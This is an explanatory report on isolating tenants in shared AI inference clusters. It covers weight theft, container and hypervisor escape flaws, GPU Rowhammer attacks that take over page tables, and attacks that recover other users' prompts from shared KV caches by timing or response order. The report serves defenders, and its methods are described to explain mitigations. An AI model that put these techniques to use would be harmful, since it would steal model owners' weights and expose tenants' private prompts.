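# Tenant isolation, hardware-protected keys and model extraction in shared AI inference clusters

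## What is a shared inference cluster, and what needs protecting in it?

An inference cluster is a group of networked machines, most with graphics processors (GPUs), that run trained AI models and send back answers. In a shared cluster, one company (the operator) runs the machines for many customers (the tenants) at once. Some tenants only send questions, while others bring their own model. A model consists mostly of its weights, the learned numbers that turn an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights and knows the architecture can run the model. The model owner is the party that owns the weights, and may be the operator, an AI developer that rents the operator's machines, or a tenant that has trained a customised version.

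These parties have reason to distrust one another. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper, describes what each one wants. The model owner wants to hide the weights from everybody else. The tenant wants to hide its prompts and the answers. The operator wants to host the weights, prompts and answers while assuring the other two parties that it cannot read them. These goals are hard to meet because a GPU answers a prompt by multiplying inputs by weights, which requires the actual values of both.

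### One request, from application to GPU and back

Red Hat (2026) traced a request through a cluster on rented Amazon machines running llm-d, open-source software that routes requests to copies of a model. The tenant's application sends its prompt over the internet to a load balancer, which passes it to a gateway that all the model services in the cluster share. Normally the prompt travels under TLS, the encryption behind secure web pages, and llm-d's documentation puts the end of that encryption at the gateway's proxy program. From there on the prompt is readable text in the memory of a machine that the tenant does not control. (Red Hat's demonstration gateway listens for plain HTTP, so an operator who copied it would have to add the encryption.)

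The proxy holds the request and calls a scheduler. The scheduler compares the available copies of the model by load, by priority and by how much of the prompt each copy has already processed for an earlier request, so it needs the prompt too. It returns an address, and the proxy forwards the request there. Red Hat gives the scheduler an identity that can read the list of model servers but cannot change anything. If the scheduler becomes unreachable, Red Hat's setting makes the gateway fall back to ordinary load balancing, whereas a stricter setting would drop the request. With the fallback, an operator who relied on the scheduler alone to keep two tenants apart within a pool of machines would lose that separation during a fault.

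A serving engine on the chosen machine, in this case the open-source vLLM, splits the prompt into tokens (word fragments) and works in two phases. In the prefill phase, it processes the whole prompt and saves two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every token at every layer of the model. These numbers form the KV cache, whose keys are unrelated to encryption keys. In the decode phase, the engine generates the answer one token at a time, using the cache to avoid repeating earlier work. For a prompt of *L* tokens and an attention dimension *d*, attention takes on the order of *L*²*d* operations in prefill but only *Ld* for each decode step. Engines also batch requests, adding a new one whenever another finishes, so a single pass through the GPU can process text from several tenants.

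The cache for one 64,000-token request to the Hy3 model takes up 10 GB, according to *Vesta* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026), which describes a scheduler built largely at the Chinese company Tencent. Operators keep the cache because it saves so much work. In the production trace behind *Vesta*, 80.6% of requests could reuse the cache for at least 90% of their prompt. GPU memory cannot hold it all, so engines move part of it to the host machine's ordinary memory, and in Tencent's design other machines can fetch it from there over the network. Some clusters run prefill and decode on separate machines, so the cache crosses the network in the middle of every request. A tenant's conversation can therefore leave traces on several machines, and *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a survey, warns that caches shared between users can leak prompts.

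The gateway encrypts the answer before sending it to the tenant, but the provider may keep copies. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. It may also hold an encrypted KV cache on the GPU machines for up to 24 hours. Approved customers can have their content left out of the logs. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) announced another option, then still in development, in which OpenAI stores content on its machines under encryption keys that the customer controls.

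The table marks what an intruder could find at each point on the path.

| Place | Tenant's data | Model owner's data | Keys and logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Prompts and answers, readable once TLS ends | None | Private key for TLS; access logs |
| Scheduler | Prompts; a record of which machine has cached what | None | Request IDs in logs |
| Serving engine and host memory | Prompts, answers, overflow from the KV cache | Adapters awaiting use; weights on their way to the GPU | Key for decrypting the weights, during loading; engine logs |
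| GPU memory | KV cache of running requests | Weights and active adapters | Usually none |
| Storage | Retained logs, sometimes saved KV cache | Weight and adapter files, normally encrypted | Encrypted copies of data keys |
| Key management service | None | None | The keys that unlock the rest; a log of each use |

### Why operators share machines

Dedicated GPUs spend much of their time idle. Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Aegaeon*, found that Alibaba Cloud had 17.7% of some 30,000 GPUs reserved for rarely used models that drew 1.35% of all requests. Letting several models take turns on a GPU is the obvious remedy, but it helps less than one might expect if a model can give up its place only at the end of a request. Suppose each of *M* models receives requests at random at an average rate *λ*, and each request takes an average time *T*. The expected number of models busy at any moment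 is then

*M* (1 − e^(−*λT*)).

In Alibaba's figures, each model receives a request about every 27 seconds and takes roughly 17 seconds to serve it. At those rates, 46.55 out of 100 models are busy on average, even though all 100 together receive only 3.7 requests a second. Aegaeon therefore swaps models in the middle of answers. In a trial deployment, it cut the number of GPUs serving a few dozen models from 1,192 to 213. Given savings of that size, an operator is unlikely to give every tenant its own hardware unless the tenant pays for it.

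What the tenants share varies, but commercial APIs most commonly serve many tenants from one model. The machine then holds one owner's weights, and the tenants have only their data at stake (prompts, answers and whatever the KV cache retains of them). Here too, reusing earlier computation saves money. At OpenAI's list prices for most of its recent models, when ten requests begin with the same text, processing that text costs 2.15 times the normal price of processing it once, compared with 10 times without the cache. Operators can limit cache sharing between tenants. Microsoft, for example, does not share prompt caches between Azure subscriptions.

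A second arrangement puts many adapters on one base model. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that customises the base model for one tenant. The usual method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves each large weight matrix *W* unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, so the engine computes with *W* + *BA*. If *W* measures 8,192 by 8,192, it holds 67 million numbers, while two thin matrices with a narrow dimension, or rank, of 64 hold about one million in total. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (Jaiswal, Arun and colleagues, 2025) describes an unnamed company with more than a thousand adapters in production. The five most popular took over 70% of the traffic, so giving each of the others its own server would have left most of that server's capacity unused. Servers in such a cluster keep a stock of adapters in ordinary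 memory and run requests for different adapters in the same batch.

Tenants in that position can slow each other down. When Jaiswal and colleagues served a rank-8 adapter alongside a rank-128 one, the slowest 5% of rank-8 requests waited at least 84% longer for their first token than the slowest 5% on a server with only rank-8 requests. *Scute* (2026) fitted the adapters of 1,024 tenants on a single workstation GPU, using compact adapter types of a few megabytes each. Anyone who copied that GPU's memory would have the private customisations of all 1,024 tenants.

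Finally, tenants can run their own complete models side by side. Yu, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Prism*, analysed traffic at Novita AI, an inference provider, where models sat idle more than 70% of the time. Their system reassigns GPU memory from idle models to busy ones in 2 MB pieces within milliseconds, and its memory component runs on more than 10,000 GPUs. Several model owners then depend on the same software to keep their weights separate, and memory that held one owner's data may hold another's a moment later.

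The size of a model or adapter affects how easily it can be stolen, as well as how much it costs to run. A model with 70 billion parameters, at 2 bytes each, takes 140 GB. That is too much for one 80 GB GPU, so the engine splits the model across at least two, which exchange data over a fast link. An adapter may take a few hundred megabytes; *Scute* gives 0.34 GB for one of rank 64. Over a steady 1 gigabit per second connection, copying the 140 GB model out of the cluster takes about 19 minutes. Copying the adapter takes under three seconds, and an operator watching for unusually large transfers could easily miss it.

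### Where encryption stops

Security engineers distinguish data at rest (on a disk), data in transit (on a network) and data in use (in memory, during computation). Encrypting the first two is routine. A thief who takes a disk of encrypted weights gets nothing of immediate use without the key. But when the serving engine starts, it has to decrypt the 140 GB of weights and load them into GPU memory. Homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, would avoid this, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for the scale and speed that inference needs.

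The weights are also exposed for a long time. The engine loads them once at startup, and they stay in GPU memory, unchanged, for as long as the service runs, possibly through millions of requests (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026, *CloakLM*). Encryption at rest protects the copy on disk but not the one in GPU memory.

Operators and model owners can narrow the gap with a key management service (KMS), software that holds encryption keys, controls who may use them and logs each use. The KMS often relies on a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that encrypts and decrypts with a key without releasing the key. The KMS usually guards a key that encrypts the key used on the weights, rather than encrypting the weights directly. Encrypting one key with another is called key wrapping.

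A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a machine, designed so that even the machine's administrator cannot read its contents. An attestation is a statement, signed by the hardware, of which software and firmware the machine is running. A key management service (KMS) can require an attestation before it releases a key. Confidential computing means protecting data in use by processing it inside an attested TEE.

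*Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft report from the US standards institute NIST, describes confidential computing as encrypting data in memory while a machine processes it. NVIDIA's current confidential-computing GPUs fall short of this description because, as Jain and colleagues point out, the hardware controls who may read the GPU's main memory but leaves the contents unencrypted. These controls restrict software that goes through the normal channels, but they may not stop someone who can get at the memory chips directly.

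### Two kinds of extraction and five attackers

"Model extraction" can mean either weight theft or query-based extraction. Weight theft means obtaining the model's weights from storage or from the memory of a running machine. Query-based extraction means sending the model many inputs and using its answers either to work out some of its parameters or to train a copy. MITRE's *Extract AI Model*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes how an attacker can collect the answers into a dataset and train a separate model to imitate them. Another entry, MITRE's *AI Intellectual Property Theft*, lists both kinds of extraction and notes that either gives the attacker unlimited use of the service without paying its owner.

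An attacker who steals the weights has the model itself, while a trained copy may be good at some tasks and poor at others. The two attacks also need mostly different defences. Encryption and TEEs are designed to prevent weight theft, and they don't stop a customer from training a copy on the service's normal answers.

Which kind of extraction an attacker can attempt depends on where that attacker starts.

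| Attacker | Starts with | Weight theft | Query-based extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API user | An account, and the answers it brings | Only through a software flaw | Yes |
| Tenant who can run code | A program or model on a shared machine | If isolation between tenants fails | Yes, on any model the tenant may query |
| Outsider with stolen credentials | Somebody else's password, token or access key | If the account reaches both the weights and their key | Yes, at the victim's expense |
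| Operator's administrator | Control of machines, storage and network | Yes, unless hardware prevents it | Yes, possibly using other tenants' logged answers |
| Someone with physical access | The server, its cables and its chips | By tapping connections or memory | No special advantage |

An attacker with stolen credentials can get around encryption without breaking it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of a model owner who keeps encrypted weights in cloud storage and the key in the same cloud's KMS. An intruder who takes over the owner's administrator account can change the rule about who may decrypt. The KMS will then apply the new rule, and the intruder can decrypt and steal the weights.

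Confidential computing is the main technical defence against the operator's own administrators. According to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, it should stop an administrator from reading a protected machine's memory or attaching ordinary debugging tools to it. It does not stop an application from writing prompts to its own logs, or protect against a compromised administrator of the service that releases the keys. NVIDIA also excludes physical attacks and side channels, which leak information through timing, power use or memory traffic. Confidential computing also cannot prevent the operator from switching the machine off.

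A model owner who rents hardware has no say over who enters the building, so physical access matters even if it seems the least likely of the five. Jain and colleagues describe an attacker who inserts a device into the connection between the host and the GPU and records the weights as they pass. The categories also overlap in practice. An outsider with an administrator's password can do much of what that administrator can, and a technician who replaces failed GPUs may also have a login.

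## Can one tenant break into another's workload?

Whether one tenant can break into another's workload depends mostly on what separates them. On the host side, they can share one serving process or run in separate containers, virtual machines or physical machines. On the GPU side, they can take turns, run at the same time, each have a fixed partition, or each have a whole card. The operator chooses both, and strong separation on one side does not make up for weak separation on the other. For example, giving each container its own GPU does not protect the other tenants if one tenant can escape its container and take over the host.

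### From a shared process to a separate machine

Tenants who send prompts to the same commercial model normally share a serving process. The operating system treats this process as a single program, so only the serving software separates one tenant's requests from another's. A bug that lets a request run code inside the process exposes the prompts being handled at the time, the weights, and any keys still in memory.

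In August 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed a chain of such bugs in Triton, NVIDIA's open-source inference server (CVE-2025-23319, CVE-2025-23320 and CVE-2025-23334). An error message revealed the name of a private memory region, and a normal feature of the programming interface then accepted that name from outside clients. Together, the bugs let an attacker who could reach Triton over the network take control of the server without an account. NVIDIA fixed them in release 25.07. A gateway that required credentials and forwarded only ordinary inference requests would probably also have kept outsiders from reaching the vulnerable feature.

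The serving engine vLLM had a related problem later that year, CVE-2025-62164. Some versions let users send prompts as arrays of numbers instead of text but did not check the arrays properly, so a malformed one could corrupt the server's memory. This could crash the server and might have let the sender run code on it. Servers that accepted only text prompts were not exposed.

**Containers.** A container is a group of processes that the operating system's kernel confines to their own files, network addresses and process list. All containers on a machine share the same kernel. In a GPU cluster they also share the NVIDIA driver, part of which runs in the kernel with full privileges. To give a container access to a GPU, operators usually install the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which connects the card and its software libraries to each container as it starts. It does this with administrator rights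 on the host, so its bugs can be serious.

Wiz found two flaws in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit that let a container escape. In CVE-2024-0132, from September 2024, the toolkit checked a file path before using it, and a crafted container image could exploit the delay between the two steps to gain access to the host's file system. NVIDIA's first fix was incomplete, and a second followed in February 2025. In CVE-2025-23266, from July 2025, a privileged setup program accepted settings from the tenant's image, which could make it run the tenant's code as root (the administrator account) on the host. Version 1.17.8 of the toolkit contains the fixes for both.

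To exploit either bug, an attacker only needed the operator to start a container image the attacker had chosen. Operators of clusters that host customers' own models start customers' images as part of the service. Root on the host then gives the attacker access to the weight files and memory of every container on the machine. A tenant who can only send prompts cannot supply an image, so they could not have used either bug directly.

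**Virtual machines.** Each virtual machine has its own kernel, and a layer called the hypervisor divides the hardware among them. A tenant who breaks the kernel inside a virtual machine still has to get through the hypervisor, which has far fewer functions to attack than a full kernel. But in March 2025 Broadcom patched CVE-2025-22224, a flaw in the widely used hypervisor VMware ESXi, after signs that attackers were already exploiting it. The flaw let someone with administrator rights inside a virtual machine run code on the host, and customers who rent a virtual machine usually have those rights.

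**Dedicated hosts.** A dedicated host serves one tenant at a time, but an earlier tenant may have tampered with it. In 2019 the security company Eclypsium rented a server from IBM and made a harmless change to the firmware of its management controller, a small computer on the motherboard that can control the server even when the server is switched off. Eclypsium returned the server, rented the same one again and found the change still there. A malicious tenant could have left harmful firmware for the next customer. IBM responded by reinstalling the factory firmware between customers.

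### Ways of sharing a GPU

The simplest way to share a GPU is time-slicing, in which the driver gives each program a turn. Every program has its own page tables, which translate the addresses it uses into locations in GPU memory. A program can reach only the locations that its page tables list. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) explains that these tables are themselves stored in GPU memory.

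Page tables do not protect the small, fast scratch memory inside each of a GPU's compute units. In January 2024 Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf of the security company Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw in GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. The affected GPUs did not clear this memory between programs, so an attacker who could run a program on the same GPU could read what the last one had left. On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, about 181 MB leaked during one query to a 7-billion-parameter model, enough to reconstruct the model's answer. Sorensen and Khlaaf did not find the flaw on NVIDIA cards. Apple fixed it in newer chips, Qualcomm issued firmware patches, and AMD added a driver mode that clears the memory between programs, but an administrator has to turn it on.

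NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) runs programs from several processes on one card at the same time, which uses the card more fully. On cards released since about 2017, each process has its own page tables, but the processes share compute units, caches and memory bandwidth. A fatal fault in one program can also end all the others on the card. MPS therefore has whatever risks time-slicing has, and also gives a tenant an easy way to disrupt other tenants' programs.

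Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), available mainly on data-centre cards, is a form of sharing with stronger isolation. It can split an A100, for example, into up to seven partitions, each with its own compute units and its own portion of cache and memory. Zhang, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *TunneLs for Bootlegging*, found that the split was incomplete because all partitions still used the same last-level translation cache, which stores recent results from the page tables. A program in one partition could fill parts of this cache, and a program in another could detect the resulting delays. On a commercial cloud, the researchers sent data between partitions this way at tens of kilobits per second.

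This is a covert channel, which works only if both programs cooperate, so a tenant can't use it to read an unsuspecting neighbour's weights. It matters if an attacker already has malicious code inside the victim's partition and needs a way to get data out. At 30 kilobits per second, transferring a 140 GB model would take more than a year, but a 256-bit encryption key would take less than a hundredth of a second.

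Tenants who have whole GPUs to themselves may still share the links between GPUs. Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues (2025), in *NVBleed*, studied NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. They sent data covertly between two cards at over 70 kilobits per second. They also used delays and performance counters to identify, usually correctly, which of 18 applications was using the link. This side channel needs no cooperation from the victim. Some of the leakage crossed between virtual machines on Google Cloud. The researchers could learn what kind of work a neighbour was doing, but they did not recover weights or prompts.

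| Boundary | What stays shared | What a failure can expose |
|---|---|---|
| One serving process | Process memory, weights, GPU | All tenants' current requests, the model, keys in memory |
| Containers | Kernel, GPU driver, setup tools | The host and every container on it |
| Virtual machines | Hypervisor, processor, memory chips | The host and every virtual machine on it |
| Dedicated host | Firmware, from one tenant to the next; the network | The next tenant's work |
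| GPU time-slicing | Driver, GPU memory, compute units in turn | Leftover data; all GPU memory if page tables fail |
| MPS | The same, but at the same time; fault handling | The same, plus crashes caused by a neighbour |
| MIG | Last-level translation cache, the card's firmware | Small amounts of data, if code on both sides cooperates |
| Whole GPU | NVLink, where cards are connected; firmware | Patterns of activity |

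### The network between machines

A tenant can also try to reach a neighbour through the cluster's network, without sharing a machine. An attacker needed only a network connection to the server to exploit the Triton bugs. Many operators manage their containers with Kubernetes, which by default lets any container contact any other in the cluster. To keep tenants apart, an operator has to add rules restricting traffic between them and a network plug-in that enforces those rules.

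The management network, which administrators use to control the machines, should be isolated separately. Jain and colleagues warn that a compromised neighbour with access to this network could reach the machine that serves a model. They cite the 2024 XZ Utils backdoor, which an attacker hid in a common compression package to allow remote access to machines.

Jain and colleagues also point to remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine read or write another's memory without going through the other's operating system. Clusters use it to move caches and pieces of models quickly. If an operator fails to divide the RDMA network by tenant, another tenant's machine may be able to reach memory meant for a partner machine. Jain and colleagues also list another tenant's GPU on the same NVLink network as a possible source of attack. These paths are part of a threat model, and the researchers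 did not measure how often real clusters leave them open.

The usual precautions are to put tenant traffic, management and RDMA on separate networks and to block connections between tenants unless there is a reason to allow them. Serving engines should accept connections only from the gateway and the machines they work with.

### Rowhammer: changing memory without touching it

All the boundaries described so far depend on memory keeping what software wrote to it. Rowhammer attacks can change what is stored without writing to it. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. Repeatedly opening one row makes charge leak from cells in nearby rows. If enough charge leaks before the chip next refreshes those cells, their bits can flip. The attacker opens only rows it is allowed to use, so permission checks don't stop the attack.

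Researchers have known about the effect in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade. GDDR6, the memory on many workstation GPUs, refreshes each row every 32 milliseconds. It also has a built-in defence that looks for heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours early. The GPU attacks get past this defence by opening many decoy rows, so that it misses the rows that matter. Hu, Brown and colleagues, in *GDDRHammer*, found that on most of the vulnerable cards they tested, a typical weak bit flipped after about 11,000 openings, similar to the weakest DDR4 memory in ordinary computers.

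To break into another tenant's workload, an attacker must run their own program on the GPU. All the published GPU attacks assume this, because they depend on precise control over which memory locations the card accesses and when. A customer who only sends text to a model does not have that control.

#### From a damaged model to a stolen one

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first demonstration of an attack that flips bits in the memory of a separate graphics card. It produced eight bit flips across four banks (sections of memory) on one NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card that some clouds also rent out. Changing bits in a neural network's weights sharply reduced its accuracy but gave the attacker no way to read the model.

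Three papers presented at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy describe attacks that go further by targeting page tables. A page table entry contains the number of a physical block of memory. If one bit of that number flips, an address belonging to the attacker points to a different block. The attacker arranges memory so that this block holds more of the attacker's own page tables. One flip in the right place then lets the attacker edit those tables and access any memory on the card, including another tenant's.

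GPUBreach demonstrates such a break-in on an RTX A6000 that several processes shared by time-slicing. Lin, Yan and colleagues read a language model's weights from GPU memory and secret keys from an NVIDIA cryptography library. They also changed a single instruction in NVIDIA's mathematics library, which cut the accuracy of models running on the card from as much as 80% to zero. Checking the weights alone would have missed the change, because the weights stayed intact. They judge that the attack also applies under MPS, but list its applicability under MIG and confidential computing as unknown.

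Hu and colleagues tested 25 cards in *GDDRHammer*, which gives the best idea of how common the weakness is. Of 17 RTX A6000s, 16 produced between 233 and 4,051 bit flips per gigabyte of memory tested. Only 9.2% of the flips on their test card fell where an attacker could use them, but an attacker needs just one usable flip. The takeover then took 63 seconds on average. In *GeForge*, Wan, Guo and colleagues got similar control by corrupting a higher level of the page tables. They found more than 1,100 flips on a GeForce RTX 3060, a common desktop card.

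#### From the GPU to the host

A page-table entry also records whether an address refers to memory on the GPU or on the host. An attacker who can edit entries can therefore try to read and write the host's memory. The input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) is meant to prevent this by limiting which parts of host memory a device may access. GDDRHammer and GeForge reached the host only with the IOMMU off. The IOMMU is off by default in BIOS settings, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026).

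The GPUBreach attack worked with the IOMMU on. The GPU and its driver exchange messages through a part of host memory that the IOMMU has to leave open. The driver didn't fully check those messages, so an attacker who controlled the GPU could send a malformed one, corrupt the kernel's memory and gain root on the host. Lin, Yan and colleagues found the flaw in every driver version they checked, from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05.

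How much this helps an attacker depends on where the driver runs. Containers use the host's driver, so the attacker gains control of the host and every other container on it, including those using different GPUs. When a whole GPU is assigned to a virtual machine, the driver normally runs inside that machine, so breaking it should give the tenant control only of a machine it already controls, provided that the IOMMU confines the card to that machine's memory. None of these papers tested an escape from such a virtual machine, so this conclusion rests on the design.

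#### What error correction changes

GPUHammer, GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge all worked on cards where error-correcting code (ECC) was switched off or absent. ECC stores extra bits to detect and repair errors in the data. On these workstation cards, it uses 6.25% of the memory and slows programs by up to 10%. Lin, Yan and colleagues found two cloud providers that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default. NVIDIA recommended turning ECC on after GPUHammer, and for about a year this fix looked sufficient.

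*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes how to open the important memory rows much more often than the decoys, and how to time this around the chip's defence. With ECC off, this method produced about 114,000 bit flips per gigabyte on an A6000, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. The time needed for a complete takeover of an A6000, including the search for a usable bit, fell from 21.9 hours to 1.1 minutes.

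With so many flips, several sometimes occur in the same small block of data. NVIDIA's ECC protects each 16 bytes with 8 extra bits, and can repair one flipped bit in a block and detect two. If three flip, it may treat them as a single error, change the wrong bit and let the program continue with corrupted data. Lin, Qu and colleagues hammered four banks of an A6000 with ECC on and recorded 94 errors that the card detected but could not repair, plus one triple flip that it did not recognise.

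Detected errors still cause trouble. On this generation of card, each one stops every program on the GPU and forces a reset. An attacker could trigger about one an hour, which would leave the machine unavailable for an estimated 23% of the time. (The card also retires a faulty row after each such error. Once it runs out of spare rows in a bank, it qualifies for replacement under warranty, which a dishonest owner could exploit.)

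Some detected errors were also useful for breaking in, because the card took about 10 milliseconds to stop the attacker's program, and the program could use a corrupted page table during that time. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 fell in suitable places, and the team used these to gain root on the host with the IOMMU off. The triple flip gave them root even with the IOMMU on, since nothing stopped the program.

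This attack works under narrower conditions than the attacks without ECC. Finding the right bits took about four days, and the break-in then took under two minutes. The team assumed that the attacker had the GPU to itself, because other programs make the memory layout harder to predict. They therefore showed a user becoming administrator of the host, but not one tenant reading another's memory on a shared card with ECC on. However, an administrator can also reach any other tenants' containers running elsewhere on that host.

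#### Which cards are vulnerable?

| Card | Memory | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | GDDR6 | Flips on 16 of 17 cards (Hu and colleagues); about 114,000 per GB (Lin, Qu and colleagues) |
| RTX A5000 | GDDR6 | About 378,000 flips per GB (Lin, Qu and colleagues) |
| RTX A4500 and A4000 | GDDR6 | About 75,000 and 73,000 flips per GB (Lin, Qu and colleagues) |
| GeForce RTX 3060 | GDDR6 | More than 1,100 flips in total (Wan and colleagues) |
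| A10 | GDDR6 | No flips (Lin, Qu and colleagues) |
| RTX 6000 Ada, L4, L40, RTX 4090 | GDDR6 or GDDR6X | No flips (Hu and colleagues for the RTX 6000 Ada; Lin, Qu and colleagues for all four) |
| A30 | HBM2 | No flips (Lin, Qu and colleagues) |
| A100 | HBM2e | No flips (*GPUHammer*) |

Large models mostly run on data-centre cards with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), such as the A100 and its successors. None of these papers has produced a Rowhammer flip on such a card, but this is only weak evidence that large clusters are safe from the attack. On the cards where GPUThor failed to flip bits, it hammered only 1 GB of memory, using methods developed for other cards. It did not test the newer H100 or B200.

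HBM is not inherently immune to RowHammer either. *An Experimental Analysis of RowHammer in HBM2 DRAM Chips* (Olgun et al., 2023) reports bit flips in HBM2 on a laboratory test board, where the researchers had direct control over the memory. An attacker on a GPU would have to get the same effect through the card's own memory controller and defences. Results for four banks of an A6000 went quickly from eight flips to about 57,000, so it would be unwise to rely on nobody managing it.

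Newer cards have better protection. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reports that Hopper and Blackwell cards with error correction inside the memory chips turn it on automatically. The A100 and later data-centre cards can also confine an uncorrectable error to the program that caused it, so another tenant's program need not crash. But three bit flips in one block could still get past these cards' main error correction, if someone found a way to cause them.

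NVIDIA updated its advice in August 2026. According to OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing among research institutions, NVIDIA advises operators to turn on both ECC and the IOMMU, use data-centre cards where security matters more, and review how they share GPUs. A driver update alone does not solve the problem. NVIDIA also suggests watching for memory errors, unexpected resets and retired rows. This should catch a careless attacker, but Lin, Qu and colleagues found that the counter for corrected errors mostly stops after a few thousand, and that an unrecognised triple flip does not retire a row.

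Better fixes would have to come from NVIDIA and the memory makers. The driver could keep page tables physically away from tenants' data, which would make the tables much harder to hammer, and it could check messages from the GPU before acting on them. Memory chips could count how often each row opens and refresh the neighbouring rows before their bits flip.

### Which boundary suits which tenant?

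A shared serving process is a reasonable choice for tenants who only send prompts. These tenants cannot supply a container image or mount a Rowhammer attack, so they would need a bug in the serving software to break into another tenant's workload. The operator should patch that software quickly, accept only text and other simple inputs, and allow access to the engine only through a gateway that checks credentials. A tenant with sensitive prompts may still want a separate process, partly because shared caches can leak information through timing.

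A tenant who uploads a model may be able to run code even if the operator didn't intend to allow it. Some model files use Python's pickle format, which can run code when a program loads the file. The operator should either accept only formats that hold plain numbers or treat the uploader like any other tenant who can run code on the machine.

Tenants who can run their own code should have separate virtual machines and whole GPUs, with the IOMMU and ECC enabled. On current evidence, data-centre cards with HBM are safer. The operator should also reset each card and check its firmware before giving it to another tenant. MIG inside virtual machines is a plausible cheaper option if the tenants can tolerate a small covert channel, although nobody has published a Rowhammer test of it. Time-slicing, MPS and containers on a shared kernel are better kept for programs from the same tenant.

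A model owner who would be severely harmed by losing the weights can use a dedicated host, which no other tenants share. This costs more, and the operator's own staff can still access the machine.

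## Can one tenant learn another's prompts from shared caches?

If two tenants' requests use the same cache, one tenant can sometimes learn the other's prompt by guessing at it and checking from the response whether the guess was right. The attacker needs only an ordinary API account, whereas reading leftover GPU memory requires running code on the machine. The attacks reveal prompts, not weights, and they don't help an attacker copy a model from its answers. A prompt can still be worth stealing, because it may contain a patient's symptoms or the instructions that a software company wrote for its chatbot and wants to keep secret.

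### Why a matching prompt is faster

The keys and values that the KV cache holds for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. Two prompts that begin with the same 500 tokens therefore have identical keys and values for those tokens, and the engine can compute them once and reuse them, which is called prefix caching. It works only from the beginning of a prompt, so a single different word at the start prevents any reuse.

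vLLM looks for matches in blocks, by default of 16 tokens each. It gives each block a hash, a short number computed from the block's contents in such a way that different contents almost never produce the same number. The hash of each block also covers the hash of the block before it:

*h*₀ = H(block 0), and then *h*ⱼ = H(*h*ⱼ₋₁, block *j*).

Because of this chain, *h*ⱼ matches a stored hash only if every token up to the end of block *j* matches. When a new prompt arrives, the engine checks its hashes in order until one is not in the cache, then reuses everything before that point and computes the rest. SGLang, another open-source engine, instead stores prompts in a tree that branches where they differ, so it can match them to the exact token. By default, both methods match prompts regardless of who sent them.

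In *Governing the KV Cache*, Addagada (2026) measured how much time a cached prefix saves on an NVIDIA A100 running vLLM 0.26.0 and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. With a shared prefix of 2,119 tokens, the first token of the answer took 149.6 ms when the prefix was not in the cache and 32.8 ms when it was. With 1,447 tokens, the times were 104.1 ms and 38.7 ms. The figures come from the server's counters, so they exclude the network delays that would add noise to an attacker's measurements.

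Anyone who sends a prompt can measure its "time to first token". If a long prompt they have never sent before gets an unusually quick response, someone else has probably sent the same opening recently.

The timing gap between cache hits and misses is not always detectable. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) found that the gap grew with prefix length and model size, and shrank on a faster GPU. On a busy server it nearly disappeared, because requests spent more time queuing than the cache saved them. Short matches are also hard to detect. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song, Pang and colleagues, 2024) estimated that one cached token saves about 0.045 ms for a 7-billion-parameter model on an A100, so a 16-token block saves about 0.7 ms.

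### PROMPTPEEK, EarlyBird and InputSnatch

Three research teams have recovered prompts from shared caches. *I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presented an attack named PROMPTPEEK. Song and colleagues presented another, which later papers call EarlyBird. *InputSnatch* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2024) presented the third. All three teams ran the tests in this table on their own servers, with simulated victims.

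| Attack | Target system | What the attacker knew | Signal | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTPEEK | SGLang with Llama 2 13B on one A100 | How the model splits text into tokens; in some tests also the prompt's template or the user's input | Order of the answers | At least part of the text in 95% of cases with no extra knowledge, and in 99% with the template |
| EarlyBird | SGLang 0.3.0 with Llama 3.1 70B, on a server with two A100s | A large collection of similar system prompts | Time to first token | 89% accuracy in recovering tokens |
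| InputSnatch | vLLM 0.6.2 with Llama 2 70B on eight A40s | The exact template and typical entries | Time to first token | Disease in 62% of cases, symptoms in 13.5% |

PROMPTPEEK infers a victim's prompt from the order in which responses come back. It exploits SGLang's default scheduling rule, which prioritizes requests that have more of their text already in the cache. The attacker sends several candidates for the next token of the victim's prompt, along with filler requests. A correct candidate matches one more cached token than the wrong ones, so its response comes back among the filler, while responses to the wrong candidates come back last. The attacker then adds the correct token and repeats the process. Some later papers say that PROMPTPEEK measures delays, which it does not. Addagada, for instance, presents it as a comparison of delay patterns.

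The success rates count partial recoveries. With no extra knowledge, Wu and colleagues recovered 899 of 1,000 short instructions in full. Of 180 more irregular prompts from an online marketplace, they recovered only 56 in full and another 102 in part. Knowing the template helps a great deal, because the attacker has to guess only what the user filled in. For one diet-planning template, 60 requests revealed the user's gender, age, weight and height, though the average for fill-in templates was about 3,100, not counting filler requests.

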